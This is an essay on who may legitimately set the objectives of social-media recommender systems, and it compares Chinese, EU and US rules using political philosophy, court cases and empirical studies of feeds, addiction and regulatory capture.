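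Theories differ over where the right to rule comes from. John Locke found it in the consent of the governed, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau in the democratic justification of the laws. For Joseph Raz, who gives results a larger role, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A rule against autoplay might meet this condition for a user who wants to sleep but keeps scrolling. John Rawls held that legitimacy demands less than justice, so someone can think the DSA is a bad law and still accept the EU's right to pass it.

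### The argument for state authority

The case for letting a state set a recommender's objective has four steps:

1. Ranking at scale shapes what people attend to and believe.
2. Power of that kind needs a justification that the people subject to it can contest.
3. Companies answer to their owners and cannot supply such a justification, but states can.
4. States may therefore set the objective.

Supporters of both the Chinese and the European rules could accept this wording but would disagree about what step 3 requires of a state.

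### Does ranking change what people think?

Some of the best evidence for the first step comes from the browser-extension experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes recruiting Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

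A language model checked the political posts in each participant's "For You" feed for eight attitudes, among them hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. For three days the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones in the other. Each experiment had a control group whose feed kept its normal order. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) and, in short surveys in the feed, rated their emotions from 0 to 100.

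| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Two degrees out of a hundred is a small change, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the first group runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be almost nothing or about twice as large. Still, Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American partisans took about three years to cool towards each other by a similar amount. The effect may not last. The final survey was the day after the experiment and already found no significant differences in emotion.

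About 74 percent of participants said that the extension had not affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes it had not made. The researchers also did not detect a significant difference in time spent, likes or reposts. People are unlikely to object to a change they don't notice, and a company or a government could make this change without an obvious loss of engagement.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* notes that the results contradict earlier findings from Facebook and Instagram, but the interventions differed. A chronological feed reorders all posts, including friendly ones, while the extension moved only hostile ones. So the first step holds in a modest form. Ranking controls what people attend to almost by definition, and it can slightly change how they feel about their opponents.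 The experiment did not test whether it changes votes or beliefs about facts.

The eight attitudes also show how easily a "democratic" objective becomes a political one. They include opposition to bipartisanship, yet a voter may reasonably think that a party should refuse to compromise. Requiring four attitudes makes a post less likely to be downranked for that opinion alone, but a government using the same classifier would still be downranking some lawful views. Chenyan Jia, who co-wrote the study, told Northeastern University that the team had removed nothing because "there might be censorship concerns".

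### Power that users cannot see

Newspaper editors also decide what readers attend to, and nobody expects them to justify every front page, so the second step needs a reason to treat a large recommender differently. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) finds one in how such systems govern. A law generally works only if people know about it, and they can break it, publicly if they wish, to protest against it. Users cannot disobey a ranking rule that keeps a post off their screens, and they may never learn that the rule exists.

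Lazar argues that power over others threatens their liberty, their standing as equals and their ability to shape their common life. Anyone who holds it must therefore be able to say what it is for, how they limit its use and what gives them the right to it. Lazar calls that right "authority" and reserves "legitimacy" for the limits on how people use power. In Lazar's view, the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions on posts, often does well on the first two requirements because its rulings tend to be reasonable and its procedures careful. It fails the third because its role rests only on Facebook's decision to create it.

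Companies can reply that users agreed to their terms. Lazar accepts that this counts for something but gives three reasons why it isn't enough:

- Someone who refuses the terms of a dominant network loses contact with everyone on it and gains no other public forum.
- Users cannot consent to harm on behalf of people who never joined.
- A society's shared conditions of debate are a matter for the whole society, and a company's customers are only part of it.

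The first and third reasons apply most strongly to very large services. A hobby forum with 2,000 members can rank posts however it likes, because members can easily start another. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users fits this reasoning better than China's duty to promote, which has no size threshold.

### When the state ranks speech about itself

The third step compares companies with states, and the half about companies is fairly convincing. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive for losing money, but users have no such power over one who damages public debate. Companies also have a stake in particular posts. Lazar believes X raised its owner's posts to the top of users' feeds after the owner complained about getting too little attention.

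The second half is weaker, because states have a bigger stake. Suppose the app with the four clips receives a fifth, in which a resident complains that firefighters arrived an hour late because the city had closed their station. If the city's government sets the objective, it can raise the score of the firefighter video (C) and lower the score of the complaint. Voters will then see less of the evidence against the closure when they judge it. A state earns the right to rule partly by letting citizens judge it, so it weakens its claim when it controls the evidence they use.

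A company that buries criticism of itself does something similar, but people can still read the criticism on a competitor's app. A state's rule applies to every competitor. States can also fine or imprison speakers, while a platform can only take away their audience. Lazar therefore describes states as both the biggest threats to fair public communication and its main guarantors, and wants elected governments to set a broad mandate but stay out of day-to-day decisions about what people see.

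"States can" in the third step is therefore true only of some states acting in some ways. Unless a state leaves its citizens able to criticize it and replace its leaders, its justification is no more open to challenge than a company's.

### Authority over the procedure and over the content

Even if a state meets that condition, the conclusion of the fourth step is too broad. A state may have the right to regulate how a platform builds its feed without having the right to choose what the feed contains, just as a parliament may decide how officials count votes but has no right to decide who wins.

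Rules about procedure would include a duty to use survey answers, an opt-out from profiling, outside audits and access for researchers. None of these requires an official to approve a message. A duty to promote "positive energy" is a rule about content. Rules aimed at a kind of harm, such as the EU's risk duties, fall between the two.

The distinction shows how much justification each rule needs. The first three steps provide a good argument for public authority over procedures, since users can't negotiate with a dominant platform one by one. They provide a fair argument for limits on specific harms, if officials publish evidence and courts can review it. They provide almost no argument for letting the state choose political messages, because the conflict of interest is greatest there.

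### The Chinese party-state's claim

The Communist Party would reject this conclusion. It says it represents the fundamental interests of the great majority of the Chinese people and has no separate interest that could conflict with theirs. Wan's essay takes this view in deriving the aims of mainstream values from "the Party and the people" together. If that were true, a Party that ranked speech about itself would only be helping people see their own interests clearly. Supporters can also point to results, as Raz's theory allows, including real protections for couriers.

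When researchers ask directly, more than 90 percent of Chinese respondents typically express support for the Party or the central government, which seems to confirm that the public agrees. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested how far fear explains such answers in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). They used list experiments, in which participants report only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. Half the participants get an extra statement supporting the Party. If their average count is 2.5 and the other half's is 1.9, about 60 percent must agree with the extra statement, yet no individual has revealed an opinion on it.

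With this method, support fell to between 50 and 70 percent. The true figure may be lower, because some people may still not have trusted that their answers were anonymous. Even so, many elected governments would welcome that level of support, and it would be wrong to conclude that the Party rules by fear alone.

But the surveys measure legitimacy in Weber's sense, as a belief. They don't show that people approve of Party media on the first screen, and some of Toutiao's early users liked the app because it had none. The belief is also partly a product of the system it is supposed to justify. Because the government decides what people see about it, their good opinion of it isn't independent evidence that it has the right to do so.

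### The EU's chain of consent

The EU's defenders rely on procedure. A directly elected Parliament and ministers from the member states' governments jointly adopted the DSA. Its measures must be proportionate, meaning they must suit their purpose and restrict rights no more than necessary. The Commission must let a company answer its accusations before fining it, and EU judges can annul the decision. On this view, nobody has to believe the Commission is wise, because others can correct its mistakes.

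This approach is closest to Lazar's own recommendation. Lazar says so, but adds that the EU "is really not very democratic". Voters do not directly elect the commissioners, who propose laws, write guidelines and, under the DSA, investigate and fine platforms. Few voters could name the official responsible for overseeing TikTok's feed, let alone remove that person. The courts are also more useful to companies than to ordinary users. If a platform lowers the weight its ranking gives to shares to satisfy the Commission, a user whose posts rank lower as a result has no Commission order to challenge.

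### The American view: a feed is speech

American constitutional law starts from the company's rights. In 2021 Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from "censoring" posts because of their viewpoint, and defined censoring to include lowering a post's visibility. Florida passed a similar law that protected posts by or about political candidates. Texas politicians said they were stopping technology companies from silencing conservatives. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued.

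The U.S. Supreme Court decided the cases together on 1 July 2024 as *Moody v. NetChoice*. All nine justices agreed to send them back, because the lower courts had considered only the main feeds of the largest platforms, not everything else the laws might cover. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion nevertheless explained how the First Amendment, which protects free speech, applies to those main feeds. When a platform uses its content standards to select, order or remove other people's posts, it makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper does with its opinion page. Kagan wrote that it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right ...". According to SCOTUSblog, five justices joined the passage rejecting Texas's reason for its law.

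The Court did not deny that platforms have great influence. In 1974 it had some sympathy with the same complaint about newspapers, but it still struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply. The Court considers a government that corrects the balance of opinion more dangerous than a company that distorts it. American law thus accepts much of the first step and rejects the third. Under this reasoning, the Court would strike down a duty to promote mainstream values.

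*Moody* does not settle whether all recommendation algorithms are expressive, however. In a footnote, the Court declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, asked whether an algorithm expresses anything if it only shows people what it predicts they will like. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, concludes that the Court protected only curation that enforces a platform's content rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reads the decision more broadly, as holding that selecting and recommending users' posts is inherently expressive.

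The narrower reading has the odd consequence that a platform free of any values, as Zhang Yiming described Toutiao in 2016, would have a weaker claim to protection than one that openly demotes hate speech. American states might then have more freedom to regulate engagement-based ranking than moderation. The Court also confirmed that governments can pursue aims unrelated to the balance of opinion. It had earlier allowed a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, because its purpose was to keep those stations in business.

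*Moody* protects platforms' right to speak from the state, but it does not establish a right to govern by setting the terms of public debate for everyone else. Lazar argues that a company that shapes relations between millions of people cannot dismiss its rules as mere self-expression.

### Washington's charge of censorship

The disagreement has become a political dispute between the United States and the EU. In July 2025, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, a staff report arguing that the DSA compels censorship worldwide and infringes on Americans' free speech. A commentary from the University of Luxembourg describes this as a turning point, because complaints by individuals and lobbyists had become a formal inquiry. The committee held a hearing of more than five hours that September.

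The second report, the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), followed on 3 February. By then the committee had demanded documents from ten technology companies. Its announcement, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech*, says the documents show that the Commission has pressed platforms in more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020 and got them to change their content rules worldwide. Agence Europe's *United States slams European Digital Services Act* quotes the charge that the EU suppresses even "truthful information".

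The Commission denies censorship and says the DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful posts. It also rejected the claim that it had interfered in national elections, according to Particle.news' *House Judiciary Report Says EU's DSA Reaches Beyond Europe*. The same summary cites a review by the French outlet TF1 Info, which found that the House Judiciary Committee had confused non-binding guidelines with legal obligations. The committee's Democrats had already answered its first report in *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which compares the duty to remove illegal content with American laws on child sexual abuse material and copyright.

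Some of the criticism is overdone. Bits of Freedom's case against Meta removed no posts and won Dutch users a lasting way to opt out of the profiled feed. Yet the February report calls the group one of several "censorous NGOs", according to its own *US pressure on the Digital Services Act in the Netherlands* (2026).

One objection that deserves a better answer than a denial is that the Commission can pressure companies through voluntary guidelines and private meetings. The number of meetings does not prove coercion, since regulators and companies have to talk, but the Commission could reduce suspicion by publishing minutes that show what it asked for.

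The other problem concerns people outside the EU. Platforms sometimes apply one set of rules everywhere because it is cheaper, so a European law can change what Americans see even though they can't vote in European elections. Lazar, who supports regulation, acknowledges this problem. Europeans face a similar one, because executives in California choose the weights for them and they have no say in the choice. A partial remedy in both cases is to let rankings differ by country, as Meta did when it gave Dutch users new controls.

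### Citizens' assemblies

Some reformers would give the decision to members of the public rather than to companies or officials. Aviv Ovadya, in *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), proposes assemblies chosen by lottery to resemble the affected population. Members would hear from experts and interested groups, discuss a difficult question at length and make recommendations. An assembly could, for instance, consider how much weight a recommender should give to a user's predicted answer to "was this worth your time?" compared with the predicted chance that the user will share the item. Ordinary people are well suited to such questions because the engineering is easy to explain and the main difficulty is deciding what matters.

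Lazar thinks the idea is worth pursuing but worries that most people do not want to be so involved in governing. Choosing members by lottery partly addresses this, because only a few hundred people need to take part instead of millions. The greater danger is what Lazar calls "participation theatre", where a company advertises its democratic intentions but controls both the agenda and what happens afterwards. For example, an assembly that may discuss bullying but not the advertising business has little power over the objective.

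A parliament could avoid this by setting the assembly's question itself and requiring the platform to adopt the assembly's recommendation or explain publicly why it won't, as the DSA already does with auditors' recommendations. The assembly's authority would then come from the legislature. For a worldwide platform, someone would still have to decide which countries' citizens enter the lottery.

### Four tests for both regimes

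Lazar argues that people should be able to know the rules that govern them, influence those rules, see that those in power apply them consistently, and hold those in power to account. These demands suggest four tests for a state-set objective.

| Test | China's Provisions | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Is the objective public? | The broad aim is, but its meaning and weight are not | The risks are, and companies publish their assessments, but not the weights |
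| Can people contest it? | Narrowly, and companies seldom do so in public | Yes, though more easily for companies and organized groups than for individuals |
| Can people revise it? | Officials can, and they sometimes respond to public anger | Elected legislators can, slowly |
| Does it treat the government's critics equally? | No | Yes in the text, with some doubt about election guidelines |

Neither regime fully passes the first test, because neither requires companies to publish their weights. The DSA does better because outsiders can compare a company's account with the audit and, if the Commission brings a case, with the Commission's findings.

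The EU and China differ widely on the second test. TikTok can call the Commission's findings meritless and keep operating in the EU, whereas the Chinese platforms that officials punished over their trending lists gave in at once.

China's response to public anger about couriers' conditions shows that it does better on the third test than critics might expect. The EU needed years to get from the DSA to its proposals on children's feeds, and those are not yet law. Speed is an advantage when platforms change their weights from month to month. But Chinese citizens can only hope that officials will listen, because they cannot elect a parliament that wants a different law, as European voters can.

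The fourth test is the most important, because a regime that suppresses its critics also makes it harder to find out that it has failed the other three. A simple way to apply it is to swap the government and the opposition in a rule and see whether the result changes. Under the DSA's risk duties, a false rumour about a minister and one spread by that minister both count as threats to civic discourse. China's 2019 content rules encourage explanations of Xi Jinping Thought but have no equivalent for people who disagree with it, so the swap changes the result.

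Fairly worded rules can still produce unfair results, particularly if companies act on guesses about what the Commission would like. Researchers could check for this by posting pairs of videos that differ only in whether they praise or criticize the authorities, and comparing how many people each one reaches.

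## Paternalism: when a rule protects users from their own choices

A government with a good claim to regulate feeds can still misuse that power by treating adults like children. The Diplomat called China's requirement that platforms promote mainstream values paternalistic, but Xi said the purpose of managing algorithms was to make the Party's voice carry further, which benefits the Party more than the viewer. Paternalism better describes rules against addictive design, which lawmakers in China, the EU and the United States all favour.

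### Four grounds for changing a feed

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because one believes it will make the person better off or promote the person's interests or values. A law that stopped every feed at midnight so that people got enough sleep would meet all three conditions. A law that made apps offer a midnight cut-off to users who asked for one would not be paternalistic, because those users would have consented.

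Lawmakers can also change a feed for reasons that have nothing to do with the user's own good.

| Ground | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| The user's own good (paternalism) | An app must stop playing videos at midnight so that its users sleep |
| Harm to others | An app must not recommend a video that mocks a private individual |
| Public morals | An app must not recommend indecent jokes, even to adults who enjoy them |
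| Protecting a government | An app must not recommend complaints about a closed fire station |

A rule can have several reasons behind it. The midnight cut-off, for example, might also prevent accidents caused by tired drivers. Paternalism is especially hard to separate from the enforcement of morals. If officials ban indecent jokes because they think laughing at them corrupts a person's character, Dworkin calls this moral paternalism, since the aim is still to benefit that person. If they ban the jokes simply because they think indecency is wrong, it is legal moralism.

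Rules for recommenders restrict companies, but they can also interfere with users, as Dworkin's example of a ban on making cigarettes suggests. The ban restricts manufacturers, but it protects smokers from a risk they have accepted, which makes it paternalistic in a way that a ban on polluting the air is not.

### Helping users or overruling them

Suppose a user wants to be asleep by eleven but is still scrolling at one in the morning. A weak paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, would be willing to switch off autoplay, because the scrolling defeats a goal the user already has. A second user knows they will lose two hours of sleep and thinks the videos are worth it. Only a strong paternalist, who believes that people can have mistaken goals, would overrule this user. A lawmaker would have difficulty telling the two users apart, because they behave in exactly the same way.

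One solution is to check whether the choice is voluntary. John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a damaged bridge, unaware of the danger. A soft paternalist would stop the person long enough to find out whether they knew about the damage, then let them cross if they still wanted to. The equivalent for a feed is to pause it after an hour and let the user choose whether to continue.

Defaults offer another solution. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that people often choose badly and that institutions should "nudge" them towards their own goals, for instance by putting healthy food at eye level in a school cafeteria. The cafeteria has to arrange the food somehow, and any arrangement favours some choices. Similarly, a feed must either play the next video automatically or not. Critics worry that nudges manipulate people, but a law that turns autoplay off by default and a company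 that turns it on both rely on users leaving the setting alone.

### The argument from preferences

Supporters argue that many of these rules do not really overrule anyone. They say platforms optimize for behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people want on reflection, so a law that corrects this objective respects people by giving them more of what they want.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn this into a mathematical model. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill. The host can't tell how the guest feels about the food from how much is gone.

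In the model, a session on an app has two parts. At first the user wants to watch, and after each video there is a probability *q* that they still want another. Once they have had enough, they may keep watching on impulse, because each video has a probability *p* of drawing them into the next one before they consider leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". If *v* is the average value of a video the user wants and *W* is the value of whatever else they could do with the time, then on average:

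**value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)**

**session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)**

Suppose *v* is 1.6 and *W* is 1. Then each wanted video leaves the user 0.6 better off, and each impulsive one leaves them 1 worse off.

| Version of the feed | Wanted videos | Impulsive videos | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
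| Interesting for longer (q = 0.857, p = 0) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Harder to leave (q = 0.8, p = 0.667) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Much harder to leave (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 0, as the user stays away | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the session from five videos to seven. The company's figures improve equally, although one change made the user better off and the other worse off. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off than not visiting (3 − 4 = −1), so they quit altogether. If a company kept making its feed harder to leave, engagement would rise steadily and then collapse.

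In the model, a more moreish feed can still be better for users. If it is also more enjoyable, so that *v* rises to 2 while users watch one extra video on impulse, its value to them rises from 3 to 4. The company is assumed to want its users to be happy, and it fails them only because it judges their happiness by their behaviour. A less plausible assumption is that users correctly foresee how much time they will waste and stay away if it is too much. Real people may misjudge this and keep coming back.

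### How far behaviour and preferences differ

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the difference on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

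Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). They also left readers with a worse opinion of that side. Users liked the engagement-based selection slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The argument from preferences therefore holds for politics on Twitter in 2023, but results for the rest of the feed give it little support. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and Milli and colleagues looked at each feed at only one point in time.

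*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimates that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. The estimate comes from an economic model that uses the results of a 2020 experiment, which included about 2,000 American adults, according to a later summary by Allcott and colleagues. Temporary incentives to use social media less still reduced use after they ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Allowing people to limit their own future screen time also reduced use substantially, though someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to set such a limit.

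For someone who spends 100 minutes a day on social media, that is 31 minutes they would rather have spent on something else. The exact figure depends on the model, and the experiment did not include children. But the estimate is based on people's own standards, and it suggests that lack of self-control is a large problem, though not the main reason people use social media. Allcott and colleagues also found that people are partly unaware of this lack of self-control, so they may not quit a bad feed as promptly as the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

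### Do regulators know any better?

Stated preferences can mislead too. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

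Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the change. It respects users by giving them what they asked for, but it may not make public debate healthier if they now hear even less from their opponents. The pool of tweets was small and half of it was chosen for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided. But the researchers chose that goal themselves, so this version goes beyond giving users what they want.

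Another objection is that officials can't directly observe what users want either. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning outsider who re-ranked a feed using a record of someone's activity would have to rely on engagement. A regulator looking at session lengths has the same problem, and may also mistake its own goals for the users'.

This is a good reason for regulators not to guess what people want, but they could still require companies to ask. A law could require survey questions in the feed, or a time limit that users set and the app enforces. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that many people would use such a limit. The limit would help less for people who don't realize they have a problem.

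The argument also does not support the duty China places on platforms to promote what officials want users to see, because it justifies replacing engagement as the objective only with what users want on reflection.

### Addiction, autoplay and gossip

The ban on addictive models in Article 8 of China's Provisions protects adults as well as children. If "addiction" means use that people want to stop, the ban is a weak form of paternalism, and the argument from preferences supports it. But the Provisions set no threshold, so an official could also apply the word to someone who happily watches for four hours a day. In DigiChina's translation, the article gives addictive models as one example of models that violate "ethics and morals", so it may also cover conduct that harms nobody.

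A similar Arkansas law would prohibit algorithms or design features that could "cause" a user to become addicted to social media or develop an eating disorder, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). NetChoice is challenging it under the First Amendment. An engineer would find the law about as hard to apply as Article 8, because almost any feed could cause addiction in somebody.

The European Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay are closer to soft paternalism. The Commission claims that the app puts people into "autopilot mode", and disputes that they are really choosing to continue. If TikTok had to turn these features off by default but could let adults turn them back on, the remedy would respect users' deliberate choices. A complete ban would also affect people who use autoplay to watch a series of lectures. As Kleinberg and colleagues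 stress, the effect of a feature like autoplay depends on what it plays.

China's penalties for celebrity gossip on trending lists are much harder to defend as help for users. People who tap on gossip may regret it later, but the published complaints were that the topics were trivial, not that they were addictive. If officials think readers would be better off with serious news, they are strong paternalists who want to replace readers' goals. If they think gossip is vulgar, they are enforcing morals, and if they want to make room for official topics, they are serving the government. A milder defence is that everyone sees a trending list, and keeping a topic off it doesn't stop anyone from searching for it. The penalty against UC Browser for exposing children's private affairs on its list is different, because it protects the children from other people's curiosity.

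### Children's feeds in American courts

Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind for that adult's own good, but when the person is a child, he put it on those who object to the interference. Many American states have accordingly limited their rules to minors and let parents make exceptions.

California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors a feed based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block the law in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sought their own injunction, which Judge Edward Davila denied on 5 August 2026. He held that a personalized feed expresses no message and is "merely a mirror that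 reflects back to users their own perceived interests". This is the narrower reading of *Moody*, under which the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to bar self-harm videos but not its prediction that a user will watch cat videos.

Comparing the feed to a mirror is awkward for supporters of the law, because there would be less reason to protect teenagers from a feed that simply showed them what they wanted. The case for the law is that the feed follows teenagers' impulses and leaves out what they would choose after some thought. The comparison and the case for the law can both be right, because a system that only predicts behaviour may express nothing and still serve people badly.

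The companies have appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supports the challenge, arguing in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive speech. On this view, a 17-year-old has interests of their own, which a rule that leaves the decision to parents may overlook. NetChoice objects that the law usurps the role of parents. That is less convincing, because parents can still allow the feed, and the state now chooses a default that the company used to choose.

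New York's SAFE for Kids Act works similarly. From 25 January 2027, platforms will need a parent's consent before they give a minor a feed personalized with data about the user or device, or send notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. They can still show minors posts from accounts they follow and answers to their searches. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports that the trade group sued on 23 November 2026. NetChoice says the rules also burden adults, who must prove their age to keep a personalized feed. If so, the law interferes with adults to protect children, not for the adults' own good.

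Other states restrict access to the whole service, and courts disagree about whether they may:

- **Florida** bans accounts for children under 14 and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. It covers only platforms that combine algorithms with addictive features. On 14 October 2026 three appeals judges unanimously let the state enforce the law, finding that it probably serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary (White (2026), *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*).
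- **Georgia** restricts access for under-16s. The same court rejected NetChoice's challenge, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).
- **Virginia** limits under-16s to an hour a day unless a parent agrees. A different appeals court refused in August to let the state enforce this, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026) reports. At a later hearing, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" (Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*).

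New York's approach is the least paternalistic because it regulates how feeds are ranked. A time limit restricts posts from friends as much as recommended videos, and a ban on accounts removes both.

### China's rules for minors and whether time limits work

China restricts both what minors see and what they may do. Article 18 of the Provisions guards minors against addiction and dangerous stunts, and it also forbids companies from pushing material that could lead a child to violate "social morals". It therefore combines protection with moral education, as many parents expect schools to do. Separate 2026 measures cover online content that may affect minors.

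On 18 September 2026 the CAC published a 25-article draft regulation that would go further, and it took comments until 17 October. China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026) reports that the draft covers algorithms, AI agents, the identification of young users and a "minor mode", with different services for different age groups. It would bar under-16s from hosting livestreams. Zheng Ning, a law scholar at the Communication University of China, defends that age limit on the grounds that younger teenagers generally lack the maturity and experience to cope with cyberbullying and irrational spending. Chinese law can treat 16- and 17-year-olds who live mainly on their own earnings as fully competent, which adds an intermediate stage to Mill's distinction between children and adults.

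The best evidence on whether such limits work comes from video games. From November 2019, China allowed minors to play online for 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on holidays, but never between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and holidays, as TechSpot recounts.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined the 2019 rules using records from Unity, whose software runs many mobile games. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion profiles, according to Shen of the South China Morning Post. The researchers used data from August 2019 to January 2020 to compare heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week, before and after the rules took effect. They found no credible evidence of a reduction, and an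 additional analysis of the 2021 rules did not change this result. PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working* reports that accounts became 1.14 times more likely to play heavily after the 2019 rules took effect. The researchers don't conclude that the rules made things worse, because they had decided in advance to disregard any increase smaller than a doubling.

The study can't show that the limits failed for every child. Its 2.4 billion profiles outnumber China's population, so some people must have more than one, and someone who switched between games or devices could look like several light players. The limits applied only to minors, but the result describes Chinese accounts overall, so steady play by adults could hide a drop among children. A child who went from three hours a day to one would not affect the result either, because neither amount counts as heavy play.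 The study does cast doubt on the claim that a national time limit quickly reduces the most extreme play. Children may have borrowed adults' accounts, or companies may not have enforced the rules.

A time limit also doesn't change the objective. A game company that may keep a child for only an hour still has an incentive to make that hour as hard to leave as possible. New York's rules would change how apps select posts, so the gaming study provides little evidence about whether they will work. To find out, researchers could compare how long teenagers with and without parental consent stay on the same app, and ask both groups whether they were glad they stayed that long. Parents who consent probably differ from those who refuse, so a fairer test would randomly assign one of the two kinds of feed to each teenager whose parents had agreed to either.

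## Capture: when a rule comes to serve firms or those in power

Capture occurs when a rule made for a public purpose comes to serve the regulated firms or those in office instead. For example, a regulator might enforce a child-protection law on recommenders in whatever way suits the platforms, or a minister might use the law to suppress criticism.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of this idea, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can subsidize an industry or keep new competitors out, and the industry can give politicians votes and money in return. The public rarely resists, because each person loses so little. Suppose a rule takes €1 from each of 100 million users and divides the total equally among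 five companies. Each company gains €20 million and can afford lobbyists, but each user has little reason to read the draft law to save €1.

The theory makes capture easy to suspect but hard to prove, since good rules can also be profitable for the companies they cover. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required, show that the rule or its enforcement repeatedly moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry wanted this and worked for it. The same test can apply to office-holders.

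Suppose a law requires the app with the four clips to rank them by how users would answer "was this worth your time?", which puts the cooking lesson first. It would be capture if a regulator who hoped for a job at the platform agreed to count every finished video as a "yes". The celebrity gossip would then come first, though the law would still promise users a feed based on their own judgment. By contrast, it would be lobbying if platforms openly persuaded parliament to repeal the law. If a platform backed the law because satisfied users stay longer, its interests would happen to match the public's, as Douyin's seem to have when regulators asked for variety. If parliament replaced the law with one that puts government videos first, that would be open state control.

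### Auditors whom the platforms choose and pay

Under the DSA, the largest platforms write their own risk assessments, then choose and pay the firms that audit them. *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) examined the Commission's original proposal and warned of "audit capture", in which platforms use their market power against their auditors. Only about two dozen services need these audits, and each is a valuable client. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to overlook or play down risks. Laux and colleagues looked for remedies in the debate about financial auditors after the 2007–08 financial crisis.

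Article 37 of the final law provides some protection by prohibiting fees that depend on the audit's result and barring a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The firm also may not sell the platform related services in the year before or after an audit. But the platform still chooses its auditor. Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* contrasts this with letting an independent body identify competent auditors.

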